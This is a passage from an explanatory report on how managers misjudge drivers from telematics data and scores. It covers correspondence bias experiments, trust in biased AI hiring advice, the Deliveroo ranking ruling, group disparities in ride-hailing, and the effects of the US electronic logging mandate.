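In a larger experiment, Pu, Abel and Carpenter found a similar error with grades (*Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, 2026). They recruited 926 Americans, about half with hiring experience, to act as hiring managers. Some saw test grades from B− to B+, while others saw grades from A− to A+. The researchers explained both scales and told participants that both applied to the same candidates. The participants understood this well enough to place the boundaries between grades at nearly the same test scores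 on both scales. But they still estimated that candidates with the inflated grades had scored 4.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher on the test, even though accurate estimates earned them a larger bonus.

The participants also relied too much on a noisy figure. When setting wages, they gave about 75% of the weight to the test score they had inferred from the grade and 25% to their earlier estimate of the candidates' ability. According to the researchers' model, most of the weight should have gone to the earlier estimate. A manager who draws firm conclusions from two weeks of infractions may be making the same mistake.

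### When the manager sees no baseline

A baseline is the result an ordinary person would get in the same situation, such as an airport's past punctuality. Participants in the airport experiment could see this baseline, but a profile built from an activity log does not include one for the driver's routes. None of these experiments compared people who saw a baseline with people who did not.

The nearest evidence comes from real admissions decisions at four American business schools, which Swift and colleagues analysed in the same paper. Applicants from colleges with lower average grades had no detectable advantage over others with the same grade, even after the researchers accounted for test scores and college rankings. The schools apparently did not correct for strict grading at all. They may have lacked the averages, since the admissions staff in the experiment estimated that they knew a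 college's average grade for only 61.5% of real candidates. Alternatively, lenient colleges may have had strengths that the researchers did not measure.

Drivers A and B show what a missing baseline can do. Suppose the fleet's usual infraction rate is 3% on motorway shifts and 9% on city shifts. An ordinary driver with A's mix of work would have infractions on 7.5% of shifts, and one with B's mix on 4.5%. A's actual rate of 6.5% is one point better than that, and B's 5.5% is one point worse, so A should lead by two points. But A's routes also add three points that B's do not. If a manager leaves a share *r* of this route effect in the comparison, A's lead will appear to be 2 − 3*r*:

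| Share of the route effect left in | A's apparent lead over B (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| 14%, as with the executives in Swift and colleagues | 1.6 |
| 31%, as with the adults in Scopelliti and colleagues | 1.1 |
| All of it | −1.0 |

A manager as biased as the participants in either airport study would still rank A first after seeing the baseline. Without the baseline, a manager who took the figures at face value would rank B first. In this example, the missing baseline distorts the ranking more than the bias does. The bias matters more when routes differ greatly and drivers differ little. If A's routes added 20 points instead of three, failing to discount 14% of those points would be enough to put B ahead.

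A manager who misjudges A without knowing the baseline may not be showing correspondence bias, since nobody can subtract an unknown number. But the manager could ask for the baseline. Swift and colleagues make this point about the admissions offices, arguing that not demanding average grades suggests a failure to appreciate their value.

How a firm presents the baseline also matters. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 306 people to compare two investment managers. One had lost 20.5% in a year when the market fell by 37.5%, and the other had gained 8% in a year when it rose by about 15%. When the figures appeared in ordinary sentences, people prone to correspondence bias preferred the manager with the gain. When a table also showed each result minus the market's, that preference disappeared, though they still did not clearly favour the better manager. People less prone to the bias chose the better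 manager either way.

### Would a transport manager do better?

None of these studies involved lorry drivers. The airport and admissions experiments used invented candidates, and the stakes in the others were small. The business school decisions were real, but they concerned students the staff barely knew. A transport manager may have driven the routes and worked with the same drivers for years, and can ring them to ask what happened. This should make it easier to allow for a driver's situation.

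Managers' working conditions may make correspondence bias more likely. Swift and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more prone to it when stressed, distracted or busy, and less prone when they felt accountable to others. Managers who rely on profiling software are often short of time, like the one at Jordan Carriers with 1,000 drivers. A manager who has to justify a warning to a union or a tribunal might take more care than one choosing next week's routes.

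Researchers could easily test this by giving transport managers the same driver records with and without each route's usual infraction rate, and asking whom they would coach, reward or warn. Until someone does, the existing experiments suggest only that managers will correct for a difference in routes if they can see it, but probably not fully.

### Too much trust in scores, or too little

When a score comes from software, the manager also has to decide how far to believe it. People can trust it too much or too little. Some distrust computed advice even when it is good, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) ran an online experiment to study the causes of this aversion, with participants acting as workers and managers.

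Recent studies of hiring have found that people trust AI recommendations too much. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes Wilson as saying that people were "perfectly willing" to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious. The 90% agreement rate in the title of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, does not by itself prove that people trust a system too much, since they should also agree with good advice.

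Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues compared how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany responded to good and bad AI advice when making hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

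Whether managers trust scores too much or too little on average is therefore only part of the problem. Whether the professionals had followed the AI half the time or nearly always, they would have failed to tell good advice from bad. A transport manager may find it even harder to tell the two apart. Someone screening résumés might notice that an AI keeps rejecting candidates of one race, but a list of low-scoring drivers doesn't look suspicious just because most of them work in the city.

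More accurate driver scores may not lead managers to judge drivers better. In Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, those who worked with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their own performance. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI may sometimes do best together when the AI is less accurate, because people then make more effort. If a driver score is right most of the time, managers could gradually stop checking it. Rather than buy a less accurate system, a firm could ask managers to write down their own view of a driver before they see the score.

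### The claim that telematics data are unbiased

Some in the industry see sensor data as a way to prevent unfair judgements. Fontana (2025), in *How driver scorecards improve fleet performance and engagement*, recommends monthly scorecards that cover measures such as fuel economy, idling, speeding, harsh braking and on-time performance. Fontana, the chief operating officer of the American logistics firm Transervice, writes that most of the data come from telematics devices, "making it unbiased", and suggests linking the scorecards to bonuses and public recognition.

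A sensor is impartial in the sense that it applies the same threshold to every driver. It also records ordinary days that a supervisor would forget. A driver whom the supervisor dislikes may well be better off judged on the sensor's record than on the supervisor's memory.

But accurate measurements can still lead to an unfair judgement of the driver. The airport figures were accurate, and they measured on-time performance, which is also on Fontana's list. Participants still gave some of the credit for a punctual airport to whoever happened to be running it. In the weight-guessing game, the scoring was exact and everyone knew the rules, yet most people bet on the contestants with the easier standard. Fuel economy on a scorecard can mislead managers in the same way.

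Calling the data unbiased could make matters worse if it persuades managers that the data needs no correction. No study cited here tested this, but it would be a natural reading of the word. Fontana suggests that firms can tailor scorecards to individual drivers and coach them in private. If a monthly coaching conversation takes place before the firm awards the bonus, a driver can explain that a new round added 20 sets of traffic lights.

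## When missing reasons disadvantage one group of workers

Whether telematics data are unbiased, as Fontana writes, depends on what "bias" means. Bias can be a wrong measurement, as when a camera records a glance at a mirror as distraction. It can also be an unfair comparison between individuals. For example, every entry for Drivers A and B may be correct, but A looks worse because A works in the city. Bias can also be a systematic disadvantage to a group, as when women, disabled drivers or union members get lower scores on average for reasons unrelated to how well they work.

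Better sensors reduce measurement errors, and route details make comparisons between two drivers fairer, but neither shows whether a group is at a disadvantage. If men and women get equally hard routes on average, the routes will distort many individual comparisons but leave the two groups with similar averages. If women get more of the hard routes, they will also look worse on average.

### How a neutral rule can disadvantage a group

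Suppose a firm offers its best routes to drivers who missed none of their last 14 shifts. In this invented firm, every driver misses 2% of shifts for no good reason, and parents of disabled children miss another 3% because the child needs them. The chances of a clean record are

- most drivers: 0.98<sup>14</sup> ≈ 75%
- parents of disabled children: 0.95<sup>14</sup> ≈ 49%

The parents are as conscientious as the other drivers, and the software has no information about anyone's children. The parents still lose the best routes far more often, because the rule doesn't account for a reason for absence that is more common among them.

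Lawyers call this indirect discrimination. In European Union law, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as a disability or a religion, at a particular disadvantage, even if the employer does not intend it. The rule is lawful if the employer can show that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Direct discrimination, by contrast, means treating someone worse because of the characteristic itself.

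### The Deliveroo ranking

The Tribunale di Bologna, the city's court of first instance, applied this idea to a worker ranking on 31 December 2020. Three local trade unions had sued the food-delivery company Deliveroo over the way its riders booked work. Every Monday, riders could reserve sessions for the following week, but those with better statistics could start earlier. The Tribunale di Bologna heard from a rider, Antonio Prisco, how much work was typically left at each stage:

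| Booking opened | Riders admitted | Hours Prisco could typically book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The 15% with the best statistics | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | One or two |

Two measures determined a rider's place. "Reliability" fell when a rider booked a session but did not log in within its first 15 minutes. "Participation" counted how often the rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 pm to 10 pm on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. The statistics covered the rider's last 14 days of work.

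Prisco testified that late cancellations had lowered his reliability from 86% to 81%, which moved him from the second group to the third. He estimated that this drop reduced the work he could book by more than ten hours a week.

The unions objected that the ranking penalised riders who went on strike, were ill or had to look after a child. A striker who had booked a session and stayed away got a lower reliability score, and perhaps a lower participation score too, just like someone who had overslept.

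### Why equal treatment of absences was unlawful

Deliveroo replied that riders were self-employed and free not to work, so their reasons were irrelevant. It also argued that they had several ways to protect their statistics. The judge, Chiara Zompì, rejected each of them:

- **Logging in and refusing every order.** The app accepted a log-in only from inside the booked delivery zone. A striker would have had to turn up at work, and a sick rider would have had to leave home.
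- **Cancelling beforehand.** This would have given the company time to replace the strikers, which defeats the purpose of a strike. Deliveroo's own website also warned that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower a rider's statistics.
- **Working without a booking.** Riders could log in at any time if a session had room, but bookings filled most of the sessions, at least in some places. Prisco had never found a free one.

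The unions called the ranking system "blind" to the reasons for an absence, and Deliveroo itself said the system did not register them. The judge found the system potentially discriminatory because it treated riders who were on strike or sick the same as riders who stayed away for trivial reasons, although their situations were different. As a result, strikers could get less work in the future.

Deliveroo's own witness undermined the claim that the system could not take account of reasons for absence. The company excused absences in two cases, when an accident stopped a rider from continuing on consecutive shifts and when the platform failed. Staff then used a program that simulated the rider's participation or removed the damaging entry. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could consider reasons when it wanted to, and had chosen not to for other lawful absences.

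A missed session causes the same gap in service whatever the reason, so a delivery company has a fair interest in discouraging absences. The court did not forbid this, and it accepted that Deliveroo could reward riders for cancelling sessions they no longer wanted. It found fault with the system because riders could not justify an absence, even with proof of a legally protected reason. Deliveroo had to show that the system was appropriate and necessary, but it offered little beyond asserting that the riders were self-employed.

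On 2 November 2020, before the decision, Deliveroo had stopped using the statistics to control access to bookings, so the court had no ongoing practice to halt. It declared the system discriminatory and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. It also awarded the unions €50,000 in damages, plus legal costs.

The formal finding of indirect discrimination concerned riders who took part in union action. The court treated this as a form of "belief", one of the characteristics that Italian equality law protects. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo’s algorithm*, explains why that mattered: the equality rules ease the claimant's burden of proof and let unions sue on behalf of workers whom nobody can identify individually. (The algorithm named Frank in Purificato's subtitle only assigned orders, according to Deliveroo,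 and had no part in the ranking.)

The judge wrote that the same considerations applied to illness, disability and childcare. But the statute at issue protects disability and does not list ordinary illness or childcare, so a rider with flu might have a weaker claim than one whose absences stem from a disability.

The court also did not measure how many strikers had lost their place in the ranking. It did not need to, because a potential disadvantage is enough in law, and Deliveroo never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics. The decision therefore strongly supports the reasoning about ignored causes, but it includes no estimate of how much work any group lost.

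### Applying the reasoning to drivers

A driver profile built from an activity log also leaves out drivers' reasons for what they did. Later judgments by the EU's highest court help show when that could be unlawful.

The *Pauni* case concerned an Italian rule that lets employers dismiss staff who exceed a fixed period of sick leave. *Pauni recounts the counting of sick days* (Maes, 2026) explains that the court confirmed that simply counting sick days can disadvantage disabled workers, because they are more likely to be ill. An employer may still be able to justify the count, for example by its need for staff who are able and available to work, but it must also make reasonable accommodation, meaning individual adjustments for a disabled worker. A haulage firm that ranks drivers by missed shifts could not defend the ranking merely by saying that it counts everyone's absences the same way.

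Care duties can matter too. A station operator asked for permanent fixed hours so she could look after her severely disabled son. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Discrimination at work* (2025), the ban on indirect disability discrimination also protects parents in her position, and their employers must adapt the work unless the burden would be disproportionate. A law-firm commentary, Mondaq's *The European Court of Justice extends protection against discrimination by association*, warns that criteria such as flexibility, availability and number of hours are particularly risky. Driver profiles contain similar criteria. A parent who has to be home by six will rarely work an extended day, and will miss the good routes if the firm reserves them for drivers who often do.

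This judgment covers parents of disabled children. A driver whose child has a cold would need a different argument, perhaps that the rule disadvantages women because mothers at the firm do most of the caring.

A driver who regularly stops for 15 minutes to pray may use the stop as the first part of a split break. Software may then classify the driver as preferring split breaks and suggest city deliveries. If that work pays less, drivers who pray during working hours could be worse off as a group, even though the log contains nothing about religion.

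The women in ATRI's survey reported more detention at loading docks than the men did. If those waits cause infractions, ranking drivers by infractions would disadvantage the women even if they planned their days as well as the men did.

Newcomers are a harder case because being new is not a protected characteristic. But if a firm gives its worst rounds to recent recruits, and most of them are migrants, a ranking that ignores differences between rounds could disadvantage an ethnic group. Newcomers may not always get the worst work, though. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in India, and one complaint was that task allocation seemed to favour new joiners or people who worked longer hours.

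### Measured differences between groups

No study cited here compares infractions, telematics scores or camera alerts between groups of lorry drivers, or measures how prayer times or newcomers' routes affect a driver profile. These disadvantages are plausible, but their size is unknown. The closest measurements come from ride-hailing.

The strongest example concerns speeding tickets. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to compare drivers travelling at the same speed. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to be cited for speeding and paid 23 to 34% more in fines. Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports no discernible difference in how the groups drove.

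The researchers found no evidence that accidents or repeat offences explained the gap, and took this to suggest animus against minorities. Ruling out two explanations does not prove a motive, but the citation affects the driver's record whatever the officer's motive. The Becker Friedman Institute notes that insurers who raise premiums after a citation are using information that is not blind to race. The results may not hold outside Florida or Lyft.

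A haulage firm that adds citations to a driver's score would reproduce the same disparity in its scores. A model that learns from citations which driving is risky could do the same. In this case, a score based on the speed recorded by a sensor and the local limit would be fairer, because it would not depend on whom the police stopped.

Customer ratings can also disadvantage one group of drivers. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024), a study of ride-hailing in Chicago, concludes that ratings can reflect racial bias and affect drivers' earnings even if the pricing algorithm never uses race. It calls for more research into whether this is wage discrimination.

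There are also figures on deactivation, which means blocking a driver's account temporarily or for good. Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023) reports a survey of 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California, carried out with a legal advocacy group:

| Drivers | Share ever deactivated |
|---|---|
| White | 57% |
| Drivers of colour | 69% |
| Born in the United States | 60% |
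| Born elsewhere | 70% |
| Fluent in English | 61% |
| Limited English | 78% |
| No English | 86% |

The survey included roughly 550 drivers of colour and 200 white drivers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap, but the way the organisers recruited respondents might. They used the drivers' group, its networks and Facebook advertisements, and they accept that deactivated drivers may have been keener to take part. Chinese and Yemeni community organisations also distributed the survey. If drivers in trouble were especially likely to hear about it from these organisations, the figures would overstate the gap. The comparison also does not adjust for exposure, such as hours worked.

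Other surveys cannot measure such a gap because they include only drivers who lost access. *Driven Out By AI*, by the Action Center on Race and the Economy, covers 727 deactivated drivers across the United States, and Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* describes a survey of 341 in New York. Even if most respondents belonged to minorities, the same might be true of drivers who had kept their accounts.

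The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* describes University of Washington research in which about 80% of the drivers whom a union helped got their accounts back, after a median suspension of 111 days. Many of these deactivations evidently could not be justified when reviewed, and by then the drivers had lost months of access.

Face recognition could disadvantage a group of workers through measurement errors. Kumar and Narayanan report that platforms use selfies to verify workers' identities and prevent fraud. Suppose the software wrongly rejects one group in 0.1% of checks and another in 0.3%. If workers are checked once a day for 250 days and errors occur independently, about 22% of the first group and 53% of the second would be wrongly rejected at least once. These error rates are invented, and none of the driver studies cited here reports real ones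 by skin colour or sex. A firm that uses such checks should ask its supplier for the error rates of each group, since an overall accuracy of 99.8% could hide the difference.

### Does fairness require more personal data?

To detect the disparity in Florida, the researchers needed to know each driver's race. They matched Lyft drivers to voter records by name, date of birth and gender, and trained a model to predict race from profile photos, names and home locations. A haulage firm that did this to check whether it was treating its own staff fairly would be building a highly sensitive file, which data-protection law restricts. But a firm without any such data cannot conclude that its scores are fair.

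The dilemma is more serious for detecting a disadvantage than for correcting one, because detection requires knowing which group many drivers belong to. An independent researcher could hold that information and give the firm only the group averages, so that no manager saw an individual's race or disability. This works badly in small fleets. If a firm employs three women, managers can learn a good deal about those three from their average score, but little about women in general.

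To correct an individual score, someone has to establish that an absence or infraction had a legitimate reason, but the reason itself does not have to be entered into the scoring software. Deliveroo's repair program worked roughly like this, since it could restore a rider's statistics as if the absence had not happened. In a haulage firm, the person who handles medical notes could instruct the software to leave out a shift.

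For some workers, even giving a reason for an absence would disclose too much. If riders have to report that they were on strike to protect their scores, the company gets a list of strikers. A disabled driver may not want anyone at the firm to know about the disability. In *Pauni*, the Advocate General, who advises the court, suggested that national judges could decide whether an employer must ask, before dismissing someone, if their absences are linked to a disability. Maes notes that the court avoided this sensitive question.

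Firms can also reduce the disadvantage without asking for personal reasons. A customer's gate log can show that a site keeps every lorry waiting, whoever is driving. The firm could also ignore one absence per driver. In the invented firm above, that would raise the share eligible for the best routes to 97% for most drivers and 85% for parents of disabled children, more than halving the gap.

Deliveroo did not need to know riders' reasons to stop using the statistics to control bookings. A haulage firm could likewise keep a score for coaching and stop using it to allocate routes, but it would then need another way to deal with drivers who repeatedly fail to turn up.

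## What studies of monitored workers have found

Researchers have interviewed and observed truckers, food couriers and warehouse workers whose work is recorded without the reasons behind it. None of these studies examined driver profiles like Granada's, but they show how managers and customers use incomplete records, and what workers do once they know the records can affect them. Researchers can also use the American rule that made logging devices compulsory to test the main argument for monitoring drivers, that it makes roads safer.

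### Truckers and dispatchers

Long-haul truckers used to be the only people who knew the conditions in and around their trucks, including their own fatigue. An interview in Trans.info compares them to ship's captains, who made the operational decisions because nobody else knew enough to make them. Monitoring technology often moves those decisions to a manager or dispatcher.

Fleet management systems send data from the truck to a distant office, where staff can use it to compare drivers on new measures and to dispute what a driver tells them. Suppose a driver calls to say that fog has slowed the run and that it is time to stop. Without data, the dispatcher can only decide whether to believe the driver, but a dispatcher with a fleet system can answer that the truck was doing 60 mph ten minutes ago and that the driver can legally drive for three more hours. Even if both figures are correct,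 the driver may still be too tired to go on.

Firms also share drivers' figures with their co-workers and families. For example, a ranking on the depot wall shows colleagues who came last, but not whether that driver had a mountain route.

Levy's *Data Driven* (2023), a book on American trucking, and the essay that summarises it explain how government rules came to support this kind of management. She uses the term "surveillance interoperability" for the resulting situation, in which governments, trucking firms and outside companies can build on each other's data collection despite having different goals. She compares the device mandate to a law that requires every worker to own a phone that makes calls. Nearly any phone on sale would also take photos and track its owner's location, so the law would in effect require a smartphone.

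According to Levy, the regulators knew that many firms would comply with the mandate by buying fuller management systems, and they based some of their cost-benefit calculations on those systems. Larger firms supported the mandate partly because they could afford it more easily than small competitors and could learn more from the data.

Many drivers see the devices as a sign of distrust. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy says that many drivers name detention and low pay as the industry's real problems. She also argues that the loss of dignity drives out experienced truckers, who tend to have the best safety records. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because long-distance trucking has long had high turnover for many reasons.

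### Customers who follow a courier on a map

Food-delivery customers can watch a courier's data in real time. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 customers of Chinese delivery platforms and 17 couriers for 45 to 65 minutes each. They avoided asking customers about particular kinds of data so that the customers would say, unprompted, what had made them suspicious.

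Customers often took what they saw in the app as evidence of how the courier was behaving:

| What the customer saw | What some customers concluded | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The courier's dot stopped moving | The courier was stalling or doing another job | A slow kitchen, a lift queue or a lost signal |
| The order arrived after the estimated time | The courier had broken a promise | The platform's estimate was too optimistic |
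| The route bent or doubled back | The courier had slipped in someone else's order | A blocked road, or a second order that the platform had added |
| The order stayed at the restaurant stage | The courier was slacking off or eating | The restaurant was behind |

One customer criticised a courier for a delay and later found that the courier had been passing through an area with poor network coverage. Another thought the platform should show when couriers were waiting for food.

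The suspicious customers were sometimes right. One courier blamed most odd routes on unexpected problems but acknowledged that some colleagues take on too many orders, which also produces winding routes. The map looks much the same in both cases. Meng and colleagues link the customers' reactions to correspondence bias, but the app also gives customers little information that could correct it.

These judgements can cost couriers money. On some Chinese platforms, when a customer complains, the company presumes the courier was at fault and imposes a fine. The platform may know better than the customer what happened, since it has the data it uses to combine orders and plan routes. Several platforms now count time spent at traffic lights towards a courier's delivery allowance, but customers don't see this in the app.

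The interviews can't show how often customers misjudge couriers. The researchers asked about memorable deliveries and moments when something seemed wrong, so they heard little about the many uneventful orders. Some customers also distrusted the data. The study took place only in China, where customers expect very fast delivery and complaints can be costly, so customers elsewhere may react differently.

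### How workers adapt to being measured

Some couriers change how they work because they know customers are watching the map. One courier interviewed by Meng and colleagues had learned the importance of "looking normal", which meant appearing to move steadily forward. Another avoided shortcuts through places with no signal, where the courier would disappear from the customer's map. Others moved a little when they had been still for too long, or delivered the order that looked most delayed before a nearer one.

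Some couriers adapted their work to how it would look in the data, while others did not. Meng and colleagues call this adaptation "anticipatory data management". It makes the map a worse guide to performance, since a courier with a smooth track may have taken the slower road. They see it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. They did not measure how much time couriers lose this way. Some of the adaptation is also good service, such as messaging a customer before a delay becomes annoying.

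For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying workers at Amazon's American-style warehouses, known as fulfilment centres, by following their online communities and interviewing 16 of them. Amazon tracks work there through devices and through barcodes on products and workers' badges, and sets rates that workers must meet. The researchers found that the labour the system tracked sometimes differed from the labour people had actually done, and someone then had to resolve the discrepancy.

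The workers also had what they called "tricks" for dealing with the system. Cheon and Erickson interpret these using the sociologist Michael Burawoy's idea of a "work game", which he developed in a factory. His colleagues there made a game of beating their production quotas. Winning relieved their boredom and gave them satisfaction, but it also raised the company's output. A trick can therefore be both resistance and cooperation. The same may be true when a driver tries to top a fuel-economy table, as long as the driver does so by saving fuel and not just by getting easier routes.

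Truckers can adapt in a way that directly affects driver profiles, because ELDs rely on them to report work other than driving. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) explains that weekly limits on working time, combined with pay by the mile, encourage drivers to record detention as off-duty time. Suppose a driver waits three hours at each of three warehouses in a week. Logging that time as off duty leaves the driver nine more hours under the weekly limit for paid driving.

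When a driver logs the time spent waiting at three slow customers as rest, a manager who later wants to know why the driver hurries or falls behind will find no sign of the waits. The driver had a good financial reason to hide them. European drivers create the same gap when they leave the tachograph switch on "break" while they unload. Logs lack a field for context, and drivers may also leave out some of the context that a log could have recorded.

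### Penalties for things workers cannot control

Kumar and Narayanan also heard complaints about missing context from gig workers in India. They interviewed 16 workers in ride-hailing, delivery and home services, and 21 other people with knowledge of the industry. Workers described penalties for things beyond their control, such as traffic. In warehouses and dark stores, which are shops that serve only online orders, rigid targets did not account for heat, bad weather or floods.

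Some penalties were large enough to wipe out a week's income. Workers could contest them through chat support, but it was poor at resolving complicated problems such as penalties and blocked accounts. Algorithms assigned the work and managed performance, but many workers believed that people were making these decisions behind the app. They may have been partly right, since people at the company set the rules, but workers still had no one to whom they could explain circumstances such as a flooded road.

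The study included too few interviews to show how common such penalties are. One of the researchers had worked for an Indian gig platform, which gave the team inside knowledge but may have influenced what they looked for.

For the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. About 90% of the American firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but they also worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a decision, that they could not easily follow the software's logic, and that the tools did not protect workers' health well enough.

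The survey asked managers, who may not notice when a tool has misled them. A manager who gives the motorway run to the wrong driver will usually never see how the other driver would have handled it. The managers' doubts are therefore better evidence about a tool than their satisfaction. The logic is especially hard to follow when a driver type is built from several layers of grouping.

### What the American mandate changed

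American regulators expected ELDs to prevent crashes by making drivers keep to the hours rules. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years before they became compulsory in December 2017, while small carriers tended to wait. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used this difference to estimate the mandate's effects.

According to Walton College's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, they analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Eight large carriers that already had the devices served as the comparison group. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the small carriers:

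effect = (small<sub>after</sub> − small<sub>before</sub>) − (large<sub>after</sub> − large<sub>before</sub>)

If violations for unsafe driving rose from 10 to 13 per 100 inspections at small carriers and from 5 to 6 at large ones, the estimated effect would be 3 − 1 = 2 per 100. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised violations equally in both groups, such as busier roads, but the estimate still includes anything that affected only the small carriers, whether or not the devices caused it.

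The ELD mandate clearly improved compliance with the hours rules. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations afterwards. Supply Chain Dive reports that, across carriers, the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% at first and later by more than half. Driving hours may have improved even more than these figures show, because drivers could easily falsify paper logs and inspectors must have missed many of the earlier violations.

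But unsafe driving seems to have increased. Single-truck carriers had 26% more violations such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Scott and colleagues explain this with the criminological idea of offence displacement, in which closer monitoring of one offence leads people to commit another. A driver who is paid by the mile and can't stretch the hours can still earn more by driving faster. A driver with ten hours left might plan to cover 550 miles at an average of 55 mph. After losing an hour at a warehouse, the driver would have to average 61 mph to get as far. With a paper log, the driver could have driven the tenth hour anyway and falsified the record.

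The mandate may not account for the whole increase. An earlier version of the research, described in Overdrive's *Study*, found that unsafe-driving violations also rose by 12% at carriers with more than 1,000 trucks, most of which had already adopted the devices. Something else was evidently raising violations too, so comparing small firms' violations before and after the mandate would exaggerate its effect.

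Changes in enforcement could also explain some of the rise in recorded speeding violations. The US transport department has noted that electronic logs take less time to check, which frees officials for other safety work. If some officials used that time to catch speeding drivers, recorded violations would have risen even if nobody drove faster. The effect would have been largest for small carriers, whose logs had only just become electronic, so comparing them with large carriers would not correct for it.

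Scott and colleagues found that after the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate took effect, crashes at small firms did not fall relative to large firms and may have risen. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Truck crashes increase after ELD mandate, study finds* gives early estimates of an 11.6% increase for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. The published paper is rightly more cautious, because its data cover less than nine months under the mandate. Those data are good evidence that the promised fall in crashes did not come quickly, but weaker evidence that the devices made roads more dangerous.

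In a later report to Congress, described in FreightWaves' *DOT*, the transport department said that inspections citing at least one hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to about 0.77% in December 2021. These percentages are so much lower than the researchers' that the department must count violations differently. The department could not isolate the effect on safety, because the hours rules changed in 2020, the pandemic brought exemptions, and a new drug and alcohol database came into use. The rule changes and exemptions also make the fall in violations harder to interpret, because some of what had counted as a violation no longer did.

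National crash totals are also a poor test. Levy notes that deaths in truck crashes reached a 30-year high after the mandate. They later fell, from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,340 in 2024, according to Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved*. Drivers were using ELDs throughout, so the devices are unlikely to explain both the rise and the fall.

### Why fewer infractions may not mean fewer crashes

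There are good reasons to enforce the hours rules. *Large trucks*, published by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, cites surveys in which truckers who reported breaking the rules were more likely to report having recently fallen asleep at the wheel. In a national sample of crashes, drivers with hours or logbook violations were more likely to have set off the crash. Long hours probably contribute to the danger, since tiredness impairs anyone's driving. But some of these drivers may take risks of every kind, in which case enforcing the hours rules would remove only part of the danger.

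Fatigue is only one of many dangers, though. The National Academies cite a federal study of 967 crashes involving large trucks. Investigators judged that fatigue was present for 13.0% of the trucks, and driving too fast for the conditions for 22.9%. If a device prevented a fifth of the crashes involving fatigue, it would cut all crashes by 2.6%. An increase of about 11% in crashes involving excessive speed would cancel out that reduction, if the two groups did not overlap.

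A driver who speeds to stay within the legal hours looks better in a profile built from hours alone than a colleague who drives carefully and overruns by ten minutes. A firm that rewards clean logs could therefore reward the more dangerous driver, even if both drivers recorded their hours honestly.

Pressure from schedules and pay also remains. Truckers, their employers and their customers have been getting round the hours rules since the 1930s when these stood in the way of making money, according to Levinson's *'Data Driven' Review*, a review of Levy's book. The mandate changed how drivers record their time but did not change the required breaks or hours limits. In one industry survey, which Levy warns was not representative, 78% of drivers said that since the mandate they had felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop.

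Other drivers say the devices protect them. According to FreightWaves, some told the government that ELDs had kept dispatchers from encouraging or forcing them to break the hours rules, and drivers paid by the mile said better records reduced errors in their pay. *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate* reports interviews about driver fatigue in which 33 participants discussed how electronic monitors and work diaries could help people rest and comply with the rules. The diaries warn drivers when a break is due, for example. None of the participants raised privacy concerns.

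These accounts are compatible with Levy's, because a device can stop a dispatcher from demanding a twelfth hour of driving even if the driver still has to rush during the first eleven.

### Monitoring combined with coaching

The mandate required firms to record hours, but not to discuss the records with drivers. Boodlal and Chiang (2014), in *Study of the Impact of a Telematics System*, tested the effect of such discussions. Their ten-month trial for the US government covered heavy trucks with and without sleeping berths for long journeys. The system monitored all the drivers, but only those in the pilot groups received feedback, coaching and rewards.

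Among pilot drivers of trucks with sleeping berths, less severe unsafe events, such as sudden acceleration and hard braking, fell by 55%, and more severe ones fell by 60%. The share of distance these drivers covered at over 65 mph fell by 42%. Fuel economy improved by 5.4% in trucks with berths and by 9.3% in trucks without them. But in trucks without berths, the share of distance driven at high engine speeds rose by 27%.

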